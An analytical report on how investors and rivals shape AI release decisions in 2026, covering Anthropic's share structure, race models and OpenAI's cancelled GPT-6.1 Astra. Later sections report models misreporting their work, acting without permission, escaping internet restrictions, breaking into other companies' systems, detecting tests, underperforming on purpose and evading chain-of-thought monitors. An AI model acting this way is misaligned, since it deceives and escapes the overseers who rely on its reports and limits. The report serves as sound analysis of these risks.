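The founders are better placed to resist investors, but they are investors themselves. Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. He may care far more about safety than about money, but the share structure doesn't ensure that he or his successors will. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their special share generally follows the votes of the public shareholders, so investors gain influence when the founders are divided. The founders also can't cancel contracts by voting, so the company would still owe Amazon $110 billion even if they outvoted every public shareholder.

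OpenAI's structure gives people outside the business more direct power. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the company. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds, under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025.

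It is not clear that the committee has ever had to. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, shortly before the planned launch. According to the company's head of safety systems in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. The article mentions no intervention by the foundation, so OpenAI's managers may have made the decision themselves.

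An earlier episode suggests that directors can use their formal powers and still not prevail. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. The dispute was not publicly about withholding a model, and the employees' threat mattered at least as much as investors' objections. But the episode may make directors hesitate to overrule management about a launch that staff and investors both want.

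Meta depends more on one person. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names him as one of the sources for Anthropic's arrangement. He can ignore shareholders who want a model sooner as well as those who want it later. Founder control therefore protects a cautious founder from investors but doesn't make founders more cautious. No shareholder vote at Meta is known to have decided a model release.

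### Timing and motive

Critics often infer financial pressure from the order of events. The Tech Trenches post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic had a binding commitment when it was worth $183 billion and had dropped it by the time it was worth $380 billion, but concedes that a timeline cannot prove intent. This timeline is particularly weak evidence because Anthropic's value rose so quickly that it would have been higher after almost any policy change, whatever the reason.

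Money has a better-documented influence on the work before a release. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic told prospective investors that the returns on its safety research are unclear and that this research competes with model development for limited computing, money and skilled staff. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work received 6 percent of the computing that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development. A safety team that cannot get enough computing may finish fewer tests before a launch. Financial pressure could therefore affect a release even if nobody mentions investors at the final meeting.

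Proving direct influence would require board minutes, internal messages or a financing contract that made payments depend on a release. Some of this evidence may emerge in court. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He said the offering had put the company in a stronger financial position to keep that promise, and the cash figures support this. Pressure from investors will make the promise harder to keep the first time it requires Anthropic to miss a revenue forecast.

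## Pressure from competitors' timelines

A rival's next launch limits how long a finished model can earn money. A developer therefore has a reason to release quickly even if training cost it nothing, its investors are patient and nobody has announced a release date.

### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose the invented firm's model earns its $1,100 million, after running costs, evenly over its commercial life, which ends on a fixed date when a rival releases something better. Just before launch, evaluators find a flaw. Repairing it would take three months, cost $50 million and reduce the expected liability by $400 million.

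| In $ million | 12-month life | Nine-month life |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in expected liability | +400 | +400 |
| Cost of the repair | −50 | −50 |
| Earnings lost in three months | −275 | −367 |
| Gain or loss from waiting | +75 | −17 |

The firm does better by repairing the model if it has 12 months to sell it, but by releasing it as it is if it has only nine. The two options break even at about 9.4 months. The cost of training isn't in the table, so the firm would make the same choice if training had been free.

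Waiting is expensive because the end date is fixed. Without a rival, the firm would earn the same 1,100 three months later and lose little more than the interest.

Earnings are unlikely to be spread so evenly in practice. If rivals catch up gradually, a delay removes the first and most valuable months. If the first three months of a 12-month life brought in 40 percent of the earnings, waiting would cost 440 instead of 275, and the repair would no longer be worth making. But customers may keep buying the firm's older model while they wait. If they spent 100 more on it during the delay, the nine-month firm would lose only 267 and should make the repair.

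If the firm expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the repair would also spare other people 3,600 in harm. The nine-month firm would expose them to that harm to gain 17.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. A developer that spends three months on a repair can therefore expect one or two new leaders to appear before it finishes.

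The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times. This overstates the rivalry between companies, because at least three of those leads ended when OpenAI replaced its own model. GPT-5, for example, lost the top position to GPT-5 Pro after 61 days. A company can delay its own next model to sell the current one for longer, but it can't delay a rival's.

Losing the lead is very different from losing all revenue. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29, a difference few customers could have noticed. Customers also care about price, speed and how hard it is to move their software to another supplier.

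Anthropic's results suggest that the top position may matter little over a few months. GPT-5.5 Pro led the index from 23 April 2026 until at least June, yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the same quarter. One quarter in a fast-growing market proves little, and Anthropic might have grown even faster with the leading model. But a model that leads for seven weeks can clearly keep earning revenue for longer than that.

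Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, which is a better guide to how long a model stays commercially valuable. Six months is shorter than either of the lifespans in the example, but it overstates the danger of waiting, because many customers would keep using the older model.

The nearest rivals of American AI developers are mostly other American companies. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. An American developer that held back a leading model for three months would therefore probably lose its lead to another American company. This weakens the argument that any delay gives China the lead, at least for delays of this length, but the developer could still lose customers to a domestic rival.

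### When both firms wait

Suppose the rival's next model also has a flaw that would take three months to repair. If the rival repairs it, the nine-month firm can sell its current model for three more months, at about 122 a month. The table shows the firm's earnings, minus the cost of any repair and plus any reduction in its expected liability.

| In $ million | Rival releases at once | Rival repairs first |
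|---|---|---|
| Firm releases at once | 1,100 | 1,467 |
| Firm repairs first | 1,083 | 1,450 |

The firm is 17 better off if it releases at once, whatever the rival does. If the rival faces the same figures, it will also release at once, and each firm will end up with 1,100 instead of the 1,450 it would have had if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though neither firm is greedy or badly informed, and both would welcome a rule that made them wait. A fine of 20 for releasing an unrepaired model would change both decisions.

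If models take 12 months to go out of date, the firms face no dilemma, because each gains 75 by waiting even if the other doesn't. Competition therefore makes an unsafe release more likely but not inevitable, and the increase in risk depends on how quickly models go out of date.

The firms could also agree to wait, but antitrust law may stop them. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and two firms that jointly delay their best models are doing that, whatever their reasons. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in 2026, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

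### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first true AI. Unlike firms in the prisoner's dilemma, which have only two choices, the teams choose how much safety to give up. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

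Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and if e is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, cutting safety rarely changes the winner because the teams' capabilities usually differ too much.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

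s = µ / (en),

or at total safety if µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity therefore both lead to less safety.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team would have to lower its own to s − Δ to overtake. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the second team, while staying behind would be worth an expected s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and there is a 70 percent chance of disaster.

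In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, so strong teams can afford to be careful while weak ones gamble. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a particular reason to cut safety, while a team that knows nothing must weigh the average benefit of cutting it. Public rankings such as Epoch AI's could have this effect on AI developers, since every company can use them to see how near its competitors are. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

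A larger field can be safer when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. Reducing enmity always helps. If enmity (e) fell from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster with five uninformed teams would fall from 60 to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

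Nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the race has one winner, that only the winner's safety matters and that precautions always slow a team down. It leaves out courts, regulators and customers who prefer a safer product.

A normal product launch doesn't fit these assumptions well. Several AI companies sell competing models at the same time, the leader changes every few weeks, and the second-place company still earns a lot. Enmity in the model's sense is probably well below 1 for such a launch, so developers should have less reason to cut safety than the table suggests.

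The assumptions fit better if AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that automated research could create a "winner takes all" dynamic, because the company furthest ahead would have the best automated researchers and could extend its lead. They also expect competition to lead some companies to release less and use their best models internally. Rivalry would then be a reason to withhold a model from customers, and a company that did so might be taking more risk, since it would be using the model to speed up its own research.

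### Conditions in which both sides stop

A later model describes when two competitors in a race would choose to pause. It comes from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* The competitors' choices depend on the gap in their capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, how sure they are that there is a prize to win, and the harm from losing control of AI, which can exceed the value of winning.

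There are four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both players pause, and in "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", both would rather pause, but each is afraid that the other will carry on. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the player behind it races to catch up.

The remedy depends on which of these situations the players are in. Verification can help in "Trust", because each player wants to stop once it is sure that the other has stopped. It does little in "Subversion", where the player behind would race even if it knew that the leader had paused. In the preprint, that player stops if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting its supply of chips does not make it stop. An agreement is also rational in fewer situations as the winner's advantage grows. A president who tells the public that winning AI is all that matters therefore makes an agreement harder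 to reach, if people believe him.

Both models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker with clear preferences. In a real company, the head of sales may think a nine-month life is optimistic while the head of safety thinks the flaw could cost billions, and the company's choice depends on whose estimate it uses.

### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models from several months to a few days. People familiar with the testing told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough as the company came under pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and was confident in its methods.

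Both accounts could be true. Automation can shorten some tests, such as hacking challenges that a computer can run and score overnight, without weakening them. It helps less when testers need to think of a new kind of attack or see whether amateurs can follow a model's instructions in a laboratory. So the number of days alone does not show how much OpenAI missed.

The timing fits the competitive explanation, since OpenAI's o1 lost the top position on 25 March 2025, by Epoch AI's dates, less than three weeks before the report. But short evaluations were not simply a reaction to losing the lead, because OpenAI had already fitted its tests of GPT-4o into one week in 2024.

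### The call to slow down together

By September 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, was warning that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could worsen the risks of AI (Amodei, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He argued that this was necessary because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, when it was helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

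Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders confirm that they have, without training being halted. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can teach them much more, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on companies using the time well, just as the three-month repair is worth 400 only if it works.

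Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's three steps, admitting outside evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. The two firms in the prisoner's dilemma need this agreement, but Amodei acknowledges that parts of it are legally difficult and would need government support. The third step is to try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

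Other laboratory heads replied within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said pacing had been a major topic of discussion inside his company, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right and the details still needed work.

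None of them promised to delay a model if the others did. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. Under Musk's version, the companies would keep developing stronger models and using them internally, so the race would largely continue.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Without government support, the companies could exchange statements but had no safe legal way to agree on a delay.

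### Compulsion and excuse

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own pace but not anyone else's. They argue that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. It is plausible that the world would be no safer if rivals carried on, but the claimed losses seem exaggerated for a short pause. A company that waits three months keeps its staff, data and base model, and on recent evidence the lead would change hands once or twice in that time.

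Saying that its rivals leave it no choice also gives a company an excuse for whatever it was going to do anyway. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he objects that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that Anthropic is currently winning the race it describes. He thinks regulation should change the incentives, and that the public should not trust the people who profit from the race to set its speed.

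Critics also suspect that leading firms want rules that protect their position. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A pause for everyone would benefit whoever is ahead by preserving the current ranking. That is a good reason to examine the details of any rule, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule that makes both firms wait benefits them and the people whom the unrepaired models would have harmed.

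Anthropic, as the leading company, may also be creating the pressure it complains of. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes its strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it sets an example that others feel obliged to match. He says this works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing induces others to race towards superintelligence too, and that Anthropic could still set an example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic's releases help set the pace that OpenAI and Google say they must match.

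One way to tell whether competition forces a company to keep going or only gives it an excuse is to look at what the company gives up while its rivals continue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a company gives up nothing by promising to slow down only if every competitor does, as long as one of them refuses. Some developers' safety frameworks contain similar conditions. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead at many points. In November 2026 he announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

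According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index, so the description is fair if he means Anthropic's place in the ranking. Google had meanwhile released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Tech Trenches takes the six weeks to be the delay that Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned, but objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check how long the delay was. If Anthropic did wait, though, a leading company can slow down for at least a few weeks without its rivals' agreement.

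## What developers did when finished models raised concerns

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Earlier that year, Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public for months, and by the end of November both companies had also interrupted or postponed training. Such decisions should be rare if budgets, schedules, investors and rivals normally determine whether a model is released. How strongly these cases count against that claim depends on what the companies found, what they gave up and whether outsiders left them much choice.

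### The cancelled Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than OpenAI's earlier models and completed more difficult tasks without help, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead on tasks without asking permission and to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and OpenAI decided the model was not reliable enough to release.

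GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions was closely related to its persistence, which customers would have paid for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance staying within the scope of a task against "laziness", in which a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. Astra was less lazy than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions, so OpenAI was giving up a selling point along with the defect.

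OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has launched new models in the past. It had already paid for the training, the launch was weeks away at most, and staff had presumably prepared for it. The research on escalation predicts that a company in this position will be reluctant to change course, but OpenAI acted on the researchers' objection.

Stopping cost OpenAI fairly little, though, because it had other models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. Suppose a firm's new model would earn $1,100 million evenly over 12 months, but $900 million of that would come from customers who would otherwise pay the same amount for last month's model. The new model would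 add only $200 million, so a two-month delay would cost the firm about $33 million, compared with about $183 million if it had nothing else to sell.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If the two models share a base model, as their numbering suggests, OpenAI had to repeat only some of the post-training. The cancellation would then have been more like a long repair than losing a whole training run.

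It is less clear that the replacement fixed the fault. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's published report of the model's test results. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for misreporting its work, so this weakness in its successor is awkward. It doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because leaving out an obstacle may be much milder than what the cancelled model did. Outsiders would need results for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests to find out.

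Outside pressure may have made the decision easier. Scripps News reported that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while technology companies faced new demands to answer for misuse of their models. After a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have carried serious legal and political risk. Publicity had raised the expected liability L in the earlier thresholds, so an unbiased firm might have withheld the model purely out of self-interest.

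The press does not seem to have forced the choice. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. But Jain had given the newspaper an interview, so the company was evidently willing to explain a decision it had already made. The case is good evidence that OpenAI can stop a launch when many people are watching, but weaker evidence of what it would do without that attention.

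### Restricting a model instead of withholding it

Mythos, which Anthropic had declared too risky for public release, is a better test of voluntary restraint because Anthropic held it back before the Hugging Face incident and the alarm that followed. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is Anthropic's own account, given months later, and nobody can observe the lead it would have had without the delay. Epoch AI's ranking, which an OpenAI model led from late April, is at least consistent with that account.

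Anthropic gave up a lead by withholding Mythos, but its revenue kept growing quickly while the public had only its older models. It never had to choose between withholding Mythos and paying its bills.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, which in September became its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards during development, whatever its release plans, and to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, but it does not forbid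 release.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying customers within days. The company kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It also began monitoring the model for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools, which OpenAI said came at "significant compute cost".

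Restrictions like these cost a company much less than withholding the model, because most customers never wanted the blocked functions, such as help breaking into a bank. The company keeps nearly all the revenue and, if the safeguards hold, removes some of the danger.

Within eight weeks, OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level, GPT-6.1 Terra. It went to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers in late October, at half the price of the model it replaced. OpenAI gave reading invoices as an example of a suitable task. The company says Terra keeps the protections it built for GPT-6 Astra, so perhaps the safeguards had proved effective and there was no reason to wait. OpenAI may also have been getting used to a danger it had recently treated as exceptional, much as NASA got used to damaged seals, and eight weeks without a disaster would be consistent with either explanation.

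Measuring how often the safeguards fail would be the best way to choose between these explanations. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller version, Sol, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The company adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, but thezvi thinks this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI again reserved the most permissive cybersecurity settings for a small approved group.

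### Pauses in training and release

On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The models then trained offline on stored copies of web content. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI intends to keep them offline until it trusts its safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models involved, so OpenAI lost training time but did not have to give up a launch.

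The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November applied to pretraining, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to a model's release. The company had separately paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

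The release pause is more relevant to the claim because it concerns models that already existed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed some launches after finding that its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models require. The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. He called the delays costly but did not name the models or estimate the cost in the passage that CyberScoop quotes.

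Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing other models. Tech Trenches points out that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, new versions of its strongest products, appeared on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The company therefore still had something new to show investors, whatever it was holding back. In his review of Amodei's second essay, Thezvi judges that, overall, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

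According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic was using the pretraining delay to move well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he might extend it if progress was unsatisfactory in January. Reassigning so many people suggests that Anthropic wanted more than favourable headlines, though outsiders have only its word for these figures too.

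The company's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, but the rise alone does not show how shareholders regarded the delay. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy it.

### What the companies gave up

| Decision | Reason the company gave | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | Too risky for the public | February to June |
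| OpenAI stops training its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised action | Replacement arrives in under two months |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Until the classifiers improve |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | Security and alignment work | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

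Most of these decisions were delays. The only cancelled model was OpenAI's, which the company replaced within two months. Guenzel's model implies that people's reluctance to waste money makes abandoning an AI model much harder than postponing it. The 2026 decisions provide little evidence of how companies handle the harder case, because no company in the table had to abandon its best model permanently without a replacement.

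The companies were also rich. Anthropic had ample cash, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. A small developer with one model and six months of cash would find the same decisions much harder. These cases show that developers don't always give in to commercial pressure, but not how often poorer companies would.

Outside scrutiny probably explains some of the restraint but not all of it. Anthropic held back Mythos before the July intrusions. Tech Trenches points out that the company's October prospectus already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, so Anthropic appears to have chosen the pretraining delay before it had sold any shares to the public. Investor pressure probably weighed against the delay. But the company also had good reason that autumn to expect new laws, and a company that expects regulators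 to ask about its safeguards may tighten them early. CyberScoop reports that a voter backlash against AI helped define November's congressional elections, and that the leader of the House Democrats had promised in September to make AI regulation a priority.

### Cases that nobody hears about

Counting the public cases would be misleading even if every case were clear, because some restraint and some pressure to launch go unreported. A company that cancels a model the public has never heard of has little reason to announce it. An employee who objects to a launch and is overruled may say nothing, especially if no harm follows.

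The invented figures below describe 40 models that worried somebody inside a company, in two different industries.

| What happens | Cautious industry | Reckless industry |
|---|---|---|
| The company withholds the model and says so | 5 | 5 |
| The company withholds the model quietly | 30 | 5 |
| The company releases it, and the objection becomes public | 2 | 2 |
| The company releases it, and the objection stays private | 3 | 28 |

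The cautious industry withholds 88 percent of its worrying models, and the reckless one withholds 25 percent. The public record looks equally reassuring in both, because the public hears of seven cases in each, including five in which the company withheld the model.

Companies have an incentive to publicise some cases more than others. A developer that cancels a model while politicians are discussing new laws may want the publicity. Incidents that make a developer look careless tend to come out more slowly, often because an outsider noticed. According to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the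 Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Anonymous employees provide a little of the missing information. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control of it. Yeni Şafak's fuller account of this reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, says that many employees of the two companies thought some unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether, others thought the problems could be solved, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

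People who contact reporters are not a representative sample of a workforce. The models these employees worried about had not been released, so their fears about profit concern what executives may do later. The article is better evidence of disagreement among employees about how to respond than of managers ignoring a known danger. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back models even when doing so was costly.

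### When a clean test result means little

The employees' main technical worries were that advanced models learn to cheat on the tests developers use to reward them, and that these models increasingly hide their reasoning. If the employees are right, a developer willing to withhold a dangerous model could still release one because it didn't recognise the danger.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already acknowledged in GPT-6 Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its tests can establish.

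Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and their test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 80 percent of such flaws, a clean result should lower their estimate to about 5 percent. If the model recognises the test and behaves well, so that the test catches only 20 percent, a clean result should lower it only to about 17 percent. In the second case the evaluators have learned little, but they may not know it, because a clean result looks the same in both cases.

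Developers can partly compensate by reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. This also seems to be getting less reliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of that drop could be real improvement, and some could be misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

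Outside evaluators disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of biological threats. Sequitur Research found large improvements over the previous model, SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Thezvi suspects that the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, but this is a guess, and evaluators who set different tasks can get different results without any concealment. These reports would leave an executive unsure whether to release the model even without pressure from investors, rivals or a launch date.

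### What a company can take back

A mistaken release does less damage if the developer can reverse it. Suppose a flaw in a model causes $100 million of harm a month, and the developer discovers it after one month. If the model is closed and the developer withdraws it immediately, the total harm is $100 million. If the developer has published the weights and people keep using the model for a year, the total is $1.2 billion, and discovering the flaw early has not reduced it. Developers of open-weight models should demand much stronger evidence of safety before release because they cannot recall the weights afterward.

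The release of a closed model can't be fully reversed either. Competitors can collect the model's answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably because it thought its earlier ones were inadequate. Once another company has trained a model this way, the original developer can't withdraw the copied abilities. Switching off an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done to other people's computers.

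A developer must be willing as well as able to reverse a release. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, it restored an earlier version that was also somewhat sycophantic because it did not want to lose other improvements. Withdrawing a model usually becomes more disruptive after release, as customers come to rely on it, even though the technical steps stay the same.

### Withheld models that keep running

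Withholding a model from customers does not prevent accidents inside the company. Many of the known security incidents at OpenAI involved internal models it never planned to release, according to the report in Mint. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The risk inside a company is greatest when models help to build their successors. OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra its first released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, which roughly means that it can contribute substantially to AI research. In the system card, OpenAI describes how such a model might alter test results, produce bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. The work could look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, but it could make later models less safe. Withholding a model from the public would not reduce this danger if researchers still used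 it every day.

Some people think developers should respond by releasing more of their models. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that this would greatly help researchers improve alignment. Outside users do find faults that testers miss, as they did within days of the GPT-4o update. But the proposal works best for faults that are visible and reversible, and it would be a poor way to discover whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

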